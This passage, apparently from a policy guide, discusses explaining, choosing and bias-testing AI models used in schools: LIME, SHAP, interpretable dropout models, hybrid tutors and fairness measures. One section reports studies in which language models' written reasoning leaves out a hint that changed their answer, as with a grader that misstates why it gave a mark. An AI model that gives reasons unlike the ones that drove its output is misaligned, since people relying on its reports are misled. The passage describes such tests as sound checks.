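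Even these margins are probably too narrow, because students in the same school share teachers, counsellors and local hardships. The evaluator can allow for this by drawing schools at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference a few thousand times, with a new draw each time. The interval to report is the middle 95% of the results. This interval covers only this year's students, so a second year's results would be more useful than further calculation on the first.

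The complex model lists thirty more at-risk students each year. If counsellors keep one in ten of the at-risk students they reach on course to graduate, that would mean three more graduates a year.

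## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained complex one

Three extra graduates a year are worth having, if the complex model really produces them. Its provider will probably say that the district can still understand each score, because software can explain it afterwards. Before accepting this, the district should find out how such software works, whether its explanations accurately describe how the model produced the scores, and whether counsellors make better decisions with them.

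### How LIME and SHAP explain one score

Suppose a neural network estimates that a ninth-grader has a 50% risk of not graduating on time. Last year the student missed 14 days of school and had a four-day suspension. To keep the arithmetic short, the network uses only those two facts.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around this one student. As Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Explainers*, the method makes copies of the student with slightly altered data, runs the complex model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. The copies most like the real student count most. The results might look like this:

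| | Days absent | Days suspended | Network's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 14 | 4 | 50% |
| Copy 1 | 13 | 4 | 48% |
| Copy 2 | 15 | 4 | 52% |
| Copy 3 | 14 | 3 | 50% |
| Copy 4 | 14 | 5 | 50% |

A straight line fits these results exactly. Each day of absence adds two percentage points, and the length of the suspension adds nothing, because this network treats all suspensions of three days or more alike. LIME's explanation therefore gives weight to absence and none to suspension.

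SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) shares out the gap between the student's score and the average score. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The software hides some of the student's facts, fills the gaps with other students' values, and averages the network's predictions:

| Facts known about the student | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 15% |
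| Absence only | 25% |
| Suspension only | 20% |
| Both | 50% |

Absence adds 10 points if the software reveals it first (from 15% to 25%) and 30 points if it reveals the suspension first (from 20% to 50%). SHAP credits absence with the average, 20 points. The suspension adds 5 points if it is revealed first and 25 if it is revealed second, so its credit is 15. The two credits add up to the 35 points between 15% and 50%.

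Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*:

credit for input j = sum over all sets S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out j, and v(S) is the average prediction when the software is given only the values of the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Two inputs require four averages, but forty would require more than a trillion, so in practice the software estimates the credits. It also works less well when inputs are correlated, because filling gaps with other students' values can create a student who could not exist, such as one with a high grade average who failed every subject.

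The two explanations of the invented score conflict, although neither method has made a mistake. LIME measured the effect of small changes, while SHAP compared knowing a fact with not knowing it. If the school had entered another student's suspension in this student's record by mistake, parents who received the LIME explanation would have no reason to check it. Parents who received the SHAP explanation would check it, but they might expect the correction to lower the risk by 15 points, to 35%. If most students have no suspension, the risk would fall further, to about 25%.

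These parents need a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the data that would change the result. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in its ruling on credit scores. Programs such as DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) search for small changes of this sort. Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman (2025) warn in *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* that these programs can suggest useless changes unless somebody restricts the search to ones that make educational sense.

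### Explanations that disagree

Different methods also give conflicting explanations of predictions made from real student data. Swamy and colleagues trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on quizzes and the share of videos replayed. They explained the predictions for 100 students in each course with LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and another method related to counterfactuals.

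The explanations clustered by method rather than by course, which suggests that they did not mainly reflect how students pass a particular course. The two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as expected, since they estimate the same quantity. LIME differed from the rest on every course. For a course on signal processing, LIME put all the weight on the second half of the term, while another method also picked out behaviour in the first week. A tutor who saw only LIME's results would conclude that early study habits hardly matter. Poor predictions can't be the reason for the disagreement, because the network for this course had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passing and on failing students) of 93.9%.

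Swamy and colleagues also checked the explanations against the instructor's map of which weeks of the course build on which. When they explained students' results in week 5, all three methods they tested gave some weight to work in week 4, which teaches skills needed in week 5. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, LIME mostly picked out behaviour in week 9 itself. This is a clever check but not a strict one, since a network could predict week 9 results well from behaviour in that week without using the prerequisites.

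Before training any network, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the grades from the first two weeks and removed the students it rated as almost certain to fail, about three-quarters of the 75,992 in the data. This step deserves more attention than it has received. They note that traditional models can match complex ones on these students and remain interpretable. Only the remaining quarter needed a network, so the debate over how to explain one applies only to them.

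Lu and colleagues trained a network on data from three semesters of a computer science course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then compared a version of SHAP with DiCE on the 67 students who took the course the next semester. The network took up to 42 assessment scores as input, in order, so the researchers could track how the explanations changed through the semester. As scores came in, each method's ranking of the assessments became more stable, but the two rankings diverged, and by the end they had almost no assessment in the same position.

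Matching exact positions is a strict test, but two random orderings of 42 items would match in one position on average, or 2.4% of them, so the methods did about as badly as random ordering. They did slightly better at agreeing on which of two assessments mattered more. Their rank correlation of about 0.2 means they agreed on roughly 60% of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

Across the whole class, both methods identified early homework as especially influential. An instructor deciding which assignments deserve extra support can probably use that result. It is much less useful for advising one student, because individual rankings often differed greatly from the class ranking. Lu and colleagues suggest acting on the assessments that both methods select and, if there are none, letting the instructor choose which method to follow. This is reasonable advice for a tutor but unsuitable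 for an appeal, because the reasons a student received would depend on the instructor's choice of method.

Gunasekara and Saarela examined ten reviews of explainable AI in education, using a search that ran to January 2024. None of the reviews discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation, although some researchers, including Swamy and colleagues, had tried to measure it by then.

A contract could at least require a measurement of how much of the complex model's behaviour the explanation reproduces. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, made this their first step. They trained neural scorers on school essays and described each essay by 61 features, such as sentence length, academic vocabulary and punctuation problems. They then tried to reproduce the neural scores from the features. Three methods that reduced the features to a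 few summary scores and added them up reproduced 26% to 86% of the variation in the neural scores, even on the essays used to fit them. A random forest reproduced 81% to 95% on new essays. They waited for this result before using SHAP to see which features mattered.

That order is right, and a requirement could adopt it. An explanation that accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores should not be given to a student as the reason for a grade. The better result is still limited, because a forest of 100 trees is itself a complex model. SHAP explains the forest, which approximates the scorer, and a forest that matches the scorer well on average may still match it poorly on the essay in dispute.

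### Reasons written beside a grade

Language models can explain a grade in ordinary English, but they don't necessarily avoid these difficulties. The explanation is another output of the model and may not describe how it produced the grade.

In several experiments outside education, researchers slipped a hint into a question and the model's answer followed it, but its written reasoning often left the hint out. According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the same is true of newer models that reason at length before they answer. An AI grader with this flaw could raise a mark because a note says that another teacher liked the essay, and then attribute the mark to the student's thesis and evidence.

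The evidence from marking is less direct. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that the reasons GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for their scores closely resembled those of human raters, and it treats this as support for using such models. This support is weak because a model that has learned from human writing can produce a teacher-like justification for almost any score.

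Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, came closer to a proper test, though on lessons rather than student work. Their models read transcripts of mathematics lessons and rated the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Language models then listed ten sentences as the most important to the rating. For smaller models trained on the task, the researchers used SHAP to choose the sentences. They deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the transcript again. If the choice was faithful, the rating should have changed.

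They conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' choices, but their figures for each model's own explanations don't show this very clearly. On average, deleting a sentence chosen by SHAP moved the rating by 0.005 to 0.033 points, and deleting one chosen by a language model moved it by 0.003 to 0.039 points, so the largest effect came from a language model's choices. In the six models they checked, each method's chosen sentences mattered more than random ones. SHAP did better when they tried one model's sentences on another, but a grader's reasons only need to explain that grader's ratings. The two methods shared only one or two of their ten sentences.

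The inaccuracy of the ratings is a bigger problem. The best model was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the same middling rating. A faithful explanation would have shown teachers how the model produced a rating, but the rating would still have been nearly worthless.

Many graders also give a separate score for each criterion, which looks like a more detailed explanation. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, examined 3,041 answers by computer science students in Spain, marked by an instructor and three commercial language models. The models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology had correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 with each other, so three scores contained little more information than one. The instructor pointed out a misconception in 15% of comments and the models in 5% to 7%. For the weakest answers, the instructor's rate rose to 31.5%,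 while the models' rates did not rise. The gap is large, although the percentages are rough because Zhao and colleagues classified the comments by searching for keywords.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate representations of marking criteria inside 25 small language models used to score essays. They took good English essays, had another model worsen each one on a single criterion such as grammar, and recorded how the scorers' internal activity changed. They then shifted a scorer's activity in the "grammar" direction and measured the effect on the score. On essays with worsened grammar, this raised the score only slightly more than a shift for another criterion did, and the difference was under 2% of the effect. A low grammar mark from such a model may therefore reflect a general impression of the essay rather than its grammar specifically.

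Most of these models agreed poorly with human markers, and none had the further training that commercial graders receive. Human markers also let a general impression influence their scores on separate criteria. The result is a reason to test a grader's criteria before printing them on a report card, but it doesn't show that every grader fails.

A school can test the program's written reasons itself. It has the program grade 50 old essays twice, adding a note the second time that another teacher gave the essay top marks. Suppose 20 scores change and the reasons mention the note in only two of those cases. In the other 18, the reasons leave out something that affected the grade. The school should first have the program grade the essays twice without the note, because some grading programs give the same essay different scores anyway.

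The reasons a program gives for a grade can be useful feedback even if they don't reflect how it reached that grade. If it comments that the second paragraph offers no evidence, the student can check whether that is true. But the school shouldn't present the comment as the reason for the grade until a test has shown that the program's comments reflect how it grades.

### Whether explanations improve teachers' decisions

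Very little is known about whether seeing an explanation helps teachers make better choices about which students to help or catch more wrong scores, and none of the education research above measures this. The studies compare explanations with one another or with the model's behaviour, and the trial of an open programming grader collected students' opinions. Mosleh and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME tend to assume technical knowledge, which most school staff lack.

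The best-known experiments come from outside schools. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But showing people a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. This result may not carry over to schools, because counsellors know their students far better than the participants knew the apartments. It is still a reason not to assume that staff will correct a model's mistakes because they can see how it works.

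A district could use former students' files to test which tool best helps counsellors find at-risk students, rather than wait four years for its ninth-graders to graduate. It would remove names and outcomes from the files and ask each counsellor to pick the students most in need of help. Some counsellors would see only the complex model's score, some the score with a SHAP explanation, and some a points table. The district already knows who graduated, so it could count how many at-risk students each group of counsellors found.

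### Require an interpretable model

Regulators can't wait for all this evidence, and they could write at least four rules now. The strictest would require interpretable models for consequential decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop *FasterRisk*, argued for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

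She argues that if an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell which. She adds that when many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. She also proposes that nobody should use a complex model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well.

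The case for choosing an interpretable model is strong when the data are grades, absences and similar records, because interpretable models are almost as accurate as complex ones on such data. Families can also redo an interpretable model's whole calculation and find the mistake, which no explanation software lets them do.

Researchers have used "interpretable" for a random forest with hundreds of trees, so providers will have a point when they object that the word is too vague to enforce. A regulator can answer by defining a model as interpretable only if a member of the school's staff can work out a student's score by hand in ten minutes, using the student's record and the published rule.

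Another objection is that a readable rule can still be a bad one. The Dutch grant agency's three-fact rule led to unequal treatment for over a decade, and publishing the formula did not prevent the problems with England's 2020 exam grades. Rudin's rule does not prevent such faults, but it makes them easier to find for anyone who checks. The Dutch case suggests that regulators also need to require someone to check.

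The rule is least helpful where an interpretable model performs noticeably worse. Rudin's condition is then not met, and a regulator who drops the condition has to accept the worse performance or hand the work back to people.

### Let the provider prove a gain

A more permissive rule would make the interpretable model the default and allow a complex one if its provider proves a stated gain in accuracy on local data. The advantage of this rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which wants the sale and has the technical staff. It also makes the district decide in advance how large a gain would justify a model that its staff can't follow. Rudin makes a similar but milder proposal, that anyone who introduces a complex model must report how accurate interpretable ones are.

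The example district might require the complex model to identify at least ten more at-risk students a year than the interpretable one, even at the lower end of the 95% range. If the two models mostly agree, the gain is 30 ± 19 students, so the lower end is 11 and the complex model just passes. If they often disagree, the gain is 30 ± 42, so the lower end is below zero and the complex model fails.

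Small districts can fairly object to this rule. With a tenth of the students and the same error rates, the gain would be three students, with a margin of error of about six even if the models mostly agree, so no provider could pass, however good its product. Pooling records with similar districts helps. A district that can't do this keeps the interpretable model, and its list would miss perhaps three at-risk students whom the complex model would have caught. If help works for one student in ten, that means about one fewer graduate every three years, which seems a tolerable loss in exchange for a clear rule.

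Providers will also be tempted to build a weak interpretable model so that their complex one looks better. The district should therefore have someone else build the interpretable model, or at least let outsiders try to improve it before the comparison.

### Leave the model free and regulate the results

The EU AI Act largely takes this approach. It requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, documentation and human oversight, and to produce output that the school can interpret, but it does not prescribe a type of model. Defenders of this approach can reasonably argue that students need correct decisions more than simple formulas. A rule about results also doesn't need rewriting when a new kind of model appears, and it lets schools use a better one.

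Some results arrive too late or are hard to interpret. The district will not know for four years whether a ninth-grader graduates on time, and if a counsellor's help works, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Good average results also don't help a student whose record wrongly includes someone else's suspension.

The other rights that supporters would cite as protecting individuals, such as the right to an explanation, depend on the model more than the Act's approach suggests. A school using a points table can state exactly what produced the flag, while a school using a neural network can choose between LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual, and the parents in the invented case would learn quite different things from each. A regulator who doesn't restrict which model schools use should at least specify how they must explain it and how closely the explanation must match the model.

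### Confine the complex model to one part

A hybrid system uses readable rules to make decisions and a complex model for other tasks, such as wording. Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, built a mathematics tutor this way. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates whether the student has mastered each skill, and fixed rules choose the next step. One rule withholds hints until the student has tried the problem. Another moves the student to the next problem once the estimated chance of mastery passes 95%. The language model receives the decision with an instruction to put it into words without changing it.

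Kadir compared this hybrid tutor with an ordinary chatbot, in which the same language model made the decisions itself. In 2,400 simulated runs, the hybrid followed the teaching rules 100% of the time and the chatbot 62.4%. The hybrid's perfect score is to be expected, because the program enforces the rules. Its log is a more practical advantage, because a teacher can use it to see which rule led to each step and change any bad rules. Six educators also compared 24 pairs of dialogues and preferred the hybrid in 92% of their judgements.

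However, the simulated students learned less from it. Their estimated mastery rose by 0.40, compared with 0.70 for the chatbot, which gave more hints (6.8 per dialogue, compared with 0.44). Kadir argues that too much help inflated the chatbot's gain. That may well be right, since students can copy an answer without learning anything, but the simulation can't show whether it is, because simulated students learn by whatever formula the researcher gave them.

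Leaving the wording to a language model also carries risk. A model told to give a small hint may write one that gives away the answer, and a log of decisions won't show this. Mosleh and colleagues propose using generative AI to put SHAP's output into friendly language. In their example, the SHAP output is a value of −0.3 for algebraic expressions, but the friendly version tells the student that the system noticed extra time spent on the last two problems, even though that value contains no information about time.

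A regulator could require that the wording step add no facts and have staff compare a sample of messages with the decisions behind them. For a message with serious consequences, such as a placement, the school can use fixed sentences with blanks for the student's data. Kadir's tutor already uses such templates when the language model is unavailable.

### The example district's choice

The district's interpretable model misses 780 at-risk students, 30 more than the complex one. If counsellors who understand the interpretable model identify 30 of those 780, or about 4%, the complex model's advantage disappears.

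Counsellors might adjust a model's ranking using information the model lacks. Suppose a counsellor learns that a student's family lost its home in August. If the model is a points table with no line for housing, the counsellor can see at once that this information is new. A network with several hundred inputs may already account for the change of address, so the counsellor can't tell whether moving the student up the list would count the same trouble twice.

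But a 4% gain is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the district can help only 1,500 students, so counsellors must remove one student from the list for each one they add. Of the students on the simple model's list, 48% are at risk, compared with about 9% of those left off. If counsellors swapped 100 students at random, they would lose about 48 at-risk students and gain about nine. To gain 30 overall, they would need, for example, 50 at-risk students among the 100 they add and only 20 among the 100 they remove. Counsellors using the complex model can make swaps too, so those using the simple model would have to gain 30 more at-risk students from their swaps than the others do.

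Nobody knows whether they would, so the trial with old files is worth running. Until it is run, the interpretable model seems the better choice for this district. The complex model's advantage is about three graduates a year, and may be smaller or absent, whereas the interpretable model would let every family on the list check its score.

A larger gap would change the answer. If the interpretable model identified only 600 at-risk students to the complex model's 750, choosing it would mean about 15 fewer graduates a year, under the same assumption about how often help works. To close that gap, counsellors would have to identify 150 of the 900 students the interpretable model missed, or 17%. Losing that many graduates for a readable table would be hard to justify, provided that the complex model is used only to offer students help and not to take anything away from them.

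### Why essay scoring is different

No one has a points table that marks essays well. In the comparison on public essays described earlier, the best feature-based scorer agreed with human markers less well than the neural one did and still had far too many inputs for a teacher to follow. If an interpretable model were strictly required, teachers would in effect have to mark the essays themselves. At ten minutes each, 1,000 essays would take 167 hours.

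The gap may be narrower than this suggests. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes language models' judgements of essays using a few readable qualities, such as thesis control and organisation. Ranking essays by their total across these qualities gave much the same order as human markers did, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. A teacher could follow how the total is calculated, but someone or something must still judge how well a student controls a thesis, which a program can't do by counting words.

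This points to a hybrid for scoring essays. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into components and lets a language model's rating affect only the component it rates. Duolingo's report on the test warns that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". The component ratings remain opaque, but a teacher can check them by, for example, rating the organisation of 50 essays and comparing the results with the machine's. This is easier than working out why a single overall score seems wrong.

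Readable features are also useful for checking a scorer that doesn't use them. Hemenway and Wolfe compared the features most associated with each score with the official marking criteria. For expression, features that matched the criteria made up 90% to 95% of the leading features' total importance. For conventions such as grammar and punctuation, they made up only 12% to 18%. One researcher decided which features matched, and the grammar features were crude, so the low figure doesn't prove that the scorer marks the wrong things. A school could fairly ask the provider to explain that figure before paying.

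The main reason to treat essays differently is that a teacher can check the score within minutes. A disputed dropout score can't be checked until the student graduates or drops out, so the family has to be able to examine the calculation. A student who disputes an essay score can have a teacher read the essay and give reasons for a mark that don't depend on how the program works. Regulating results is therefore sensible for essay scoring if the school tests the scorer on its own students' essays and re-marks on request. For a qualification that decides university entry, a teacher should also read every essay near a grade boundary, whether or not the student asks.

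## Testing for unfair treatment of groups of students

A system can work well on average but badly for one group. For example, the invented essay scorer described earlier agreed with teachers less often on essays by students still learning English. A school that judges a system by its results therefore has to check them separately for each group. Someone has to choose the groups, obtain data about them, pick a measure, decide how large a difference to tolerate, deal with groups too small to measure, and repeat the test once the system is in use. Picking the measure causes most of the disagreement, because the same list of flagged students can be fair on one measure and unfair on another.

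### Choosing the groups

Testing only for characteristics that the model uses can miss unfair treatment, as the Dutch grant checks show. The agency wanted to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It used its three-fact rule to help decide whom to investigate, sometimes with a home visit. The rule did not use students' origin. Distance from the parents' address seems a sensible fact to consider, since a student who rents a room two streets from home is easier to doubt than one who has moved across the country.

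But families differ in where they live and which courses their children take. Suppose two groups of 10,000 grant holders each contain 300 students who claim wrongly, and the rule selects 10% of one group and 30% of the other, whether or not their claims are honest. Inspectors then visit 970 honest students in the first group and 2,910 in the second. Someone could read the rule in a minute and miss this difference, because it depends on the students as well as the rule. An interpretable model therefore needs the same group test as a complex one.

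The list of groups should start with those that discrimination law protects, such as ethnic groups, women and disabled students. The evaluator then adds groups that the tool might fail, such as people writing in a second language for an AI-writing detector, or students with darker skin and students with tics for webcam monitoring. The evaluator should fix the list before seeing any results, because 40 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level produce, on average, about two "significant" differences by chance alone.

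### Obtaining the data lawfully

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* stresses cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This can easily happen with grant checks. An agency that mostly visits one group will mostly catch members of that group, and its records will then seem to justify the visits.

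To test for ethnic bias, the evaluator has to know the students' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of data that organisations generally may not process. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* also lists religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation among the special categories. Sex, age and family income are not special categories, so a school can test for bias by sex, age or family income under the ordinary data rules.

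In July 2026, the EU added an exception for the special categories to the Act, replacing a narrower one in Article 10. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The provider has to restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deployers may use the exception on the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require them to test, so a contract has to specify who will.

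The ban on sharing is awkward because the school usually knows its students' backgrounds and the provider does not. It is probably safest for the school to run the test and send the provider only the counts for each group, provided no count is small enough to identify anyone. The school should also keep those counts after deleting the personal data, so that it can compare them with next year's test. If a school has no records of ethnicity, a national statistics office may be able to help. Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by migration background for the investigation of the Dutch grant checks, so the investigators did not need to know any individual student's origin.

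American schools already record race for federal reporting, so for them the data are rarely the obstacle.

### Three measures that conflict

Equal precision means that flags are correct equally often in every group. Equal false alarm rates mean that students who are not at risk have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in every group. Equal miss rates mean that at-risk students have the same chance of being overlooked in every group. Some researchers also use statistical parity, which requires the system to give the favourable result to an equal share of each group, regardless of whether its predictions are right. Teodorescu and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the AI Act doesn't specify which measure to use.

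Suppose the students in the example district belong to two groups, and the complex model's 1,500 flags fall as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| At risk | 700 (10%) | 800 (26.7%) |
| Flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 450 |
| Flagged wrongly | 300 | 450 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| False alarm rate | 4.8% | 20.5% |

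The provider and a parent can both be right when the provider points out that a flag is correct half the time in both groups, and the parent of a student in group B replies that students who are going to graduate are over four times as likely to be wrongly flagged there as in the other group.

The difference follows from how the four quantities fit together. The number of correct flags is the number of at-risk students multiplied by the share the model finds, which is 1 − miss rate. Each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, or exactly one when precision is 50%. So:

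wrong flags = at-risk students × (1 − miss rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing both sides by the number of students not at risk gives the false alarm rate. With the base rate as the share of the group who are at risk:

false alarm rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × (1 − miss rate) × [(1 − precision) / precision]

The false alarm rate for group A is (0.10 / 0.90) × 0.429 × 1, or 4.8%. For group B it is (0.267 / 0.733) × 0.5625 × 1, or 20.5%. The difference in base rates alone makes group B's false alarm rate 3.3 times as high as group A's. The model also finds a larger share of group B's at-risk students, which increases the ratio by a further factor of 1.3.

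The district could equalise the miss rates too. If the model flagged 700 students in group A and 800 in group B and was right about half of each, both miss rates would be 50%, and the list would still have 1,500 names. The false alarm rates would then be 5.6% and 18.2%. When base rates differ, a model that finds any at-risk students can equalise all three measures only if it never raises a false alarm, and no dropout model comes close to that.

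Lowering group B's false alarm rate to group A's 4.8% would leave about 105 wrong flags in group B. At 50% precision, the model would find only about 105 of the 800 at-risk students there. A stricter threshold would normally raise precision, but even at 70% precision the model would find about 245, compared with 450 now.

People who favour equal precision say that the model only reflects a real difference in graduation rates, and that a flag should mean the same thing for every student. People who favour equal false alarm rates answer that a student who is going to graduate should not be more likely to be flagged because others in her group won't, especially if worse schools are the reason. I think we can often settle this by looking at how the flag is used, though not by arithmetic.

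### When a flag brings help and when it brings suspicion

If a flag leads to a phone call and an offer of tutoring, missing an at-risk student is a worse error than a false alarm. In that case, group A has grounds for complaint, because the model misses 57% of its at-risk students, compared with 44% in group B. Someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the system was unfair to group B. If the flag led to a misconduct inquiry instead, the false alarm rate would matter most, and group B would have grounds for complaint.

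Many uses can both help and harm students. A flag meant to offer help can lower a teacher's expectations, and when support places are limited, a student flagged by mistake takes a place from another student. Requirements should therefore specify the fairness measure for each use, and a school that starts using an existing score for a new purpose should test it again.

Tools that flag suspected cheating are harder to test, because nobody knows who really cheated. Records of past accusations show only whom the staff suspected. It is safer to test these tools on people known to be innocent. Testers can run an AI-writing detector on essays that students wrote before chatbots existed, and they can ask volunteers from each group to sit a mock exam under webcam monitoring, with nothing to gain from cheating. These tests give a false alarm rate for each group without requiring an estimate of how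 common cheating is.

### Predictions of who finishes college

Real models show the same conflict. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The study predicted which of those who went to a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to leave high school. The 27 inputs included grades, family background and facts about the school. The researchers trained four kinds of model on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

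The table gives the results for a random forest, where a prediction of no degree counts as a flag. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates and the share of each group who got a degree.

| Group | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| White | 12% | 65% | 53% | 73% |
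| Hispanic | 21% | 28% | 66% | 76% |
| Black | 19% | 33% | 74% | 75% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. Among students who went on to graduate, the model did wrongly predict failure much more often for those who were Black or Hispanic. But the conclusion doesn't seem to hold overall, since accuracy is about the same in every group and predictions of failure are most reliable for Black students. Using the model to reject applicants would do the most harm to capable Black and Hispanic ones, while using it to offer support would miss about two-thirds of the White students who needed help. Gándara and colleagues make a similar point about how the model is used, though they warn that flagging students, even to help them, can encourage staff to see minority students as likely failures.

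### Removing race and correcting the model

Removing race from a model's inputs does little to make its predictions fairer, because other inputs carry much of the same information. In earlier research that Gándara and colleagues summarise, racial gaps in dropout predictions at a large university largely persisted whether or not the model used characteristics such as race. Including them left accuracy unchanged and made the predictions slightly fairer. In a separate study of Virginia's community colleges, leaving them out changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing race may still be worthwhile for legal reasons or to reassure families, but the results need to be tested for unfair treatment either way.

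Gándara and colleagues also tried four ways of correcting the random forest:

- Reweighting gives more influence in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups. It barely helped.
- A disparate impact remover alters the other inputs so that they reveal less about race. It reduced the gaps, most clearly for Black students.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction builds a fairness condition into the training. It was the most effective overall.
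- A meta-fair classifier also trains the model under a fairness condition. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in how often the model predicted success.

None of the corrections removed the disparities completely. Most lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, which many schools would accept. The meta-fair classifier apparently raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising for a method that adds a constraint to a model. Somebody should reproduce this result before a school relies on it. *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Opoku, Pei and Xing, 2025) likewise found, using data from the Open University in Britain, that corrections reduced disparities with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

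These methods allowed only two categories for race, so the researchers had to combine Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one "unprivileged" group. A correction can close the gap for the combined group but leave it open for one of the three, so the evaluator should check each group separately afterwards.

A school may not need a correction. Gándara and colleagues found that their four models, including a logistic regression and a single decision tree, did not differ significantly in accuracy but did differ in how unequal their errors were between groups. When several models are about equally accurate, the school can choose the one with the smallest gap between groups on the error that matters and lose almost no accuracy.

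### Marks and feedback from language models

There is less evidence on language models. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, cites two studies. In one, from 2025, AI assistants for teachers recommended harsher approaches for struggling students whose names suggested they were Black. In the other, an AI grader gave lower scores to essays by Black students than to essays by Asian students, reproducing a gap already present in human scoring.

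The first finding is easier to interpret because, if the requests differed only in the name, nothing about the students could justify the difference. The second shows that the grader did not create the gap, but not whether the human scorers were biased or the essays differed in quality. A school can investigate this by having two teachers mark the essays without seeing who wrote them, then comparing the machine's average error for each group.

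The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. The hypothetical essay scorer disagreed with the teacher on 70 of 200 essays by English learners. If all 70 scores were off by one point, with 50 too low and 20 too high, the scorer gave these students 0.15 points less on average than the teacher did. If 35 were too low and 35 too high, its scores would still be unreliable for these students, but they would not be lower on average.

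Knox wants districts to run a bias test before buying any AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children, and to reject tools that fail. The evaluator would submit nearly identical work, changing the writer's name and the signs of their background and speech.

It is simple to test whether students' names affect a chatbot's marks. Suppose a school submits 200 essays twice, once with a name common among White students and once with a name common among Black students. With the second name, the mark falls on 20 essays, rises on eight and stays the same on the rest. A chatbot's marks vary somewhat anyway, but random variation should raise them as often as it lowers them, and it would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to eight only about 4% of the time. The school therefore has reason to suspect bias and should repeat the test on more essays. Removing names before marking would prevent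 this particular problem.

Changing the speech patterns is harder, because it changes the work being marked. A lower mark for dialect may be legitimate in a test of formal English but unfair in a history essay, so teachers have to decide beforehand what the marking guide allows. Written feedback also needs human judgement. Two teachers can rate how harsh each response is without knowing which name was in the request.

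### Setting a tolerance

Schools should decide the largest gap they will accept before anyone sees the results, because someone who has already paid for the software can find almost any gap acceptable. For examination monitoring, a school might require that the false alarm rates of any two groups differ by no more than two percentage points. If the example district used its flags for this purpose, the gap between groups A and B would be 15.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points, so the system would clearly fail.

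Many results will be less clear. A fair rule is that the provider passes only if the whole 95% range lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole range lies outside it. Any other result is inconclusive and requires more data. Without an inconclusive outcome, a provider could pass by testing so few students that no gap would be statistically significant.

Borrowing a tolerance from another field is risky. American employment regulators have traditionally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If every flagged student got a place on a summer course, 8.6% of group A and 30% of group B would get one, a ratio of 0.29. The district would fail the test by a wide margin, but mainly because group B contains far more students who need the course.

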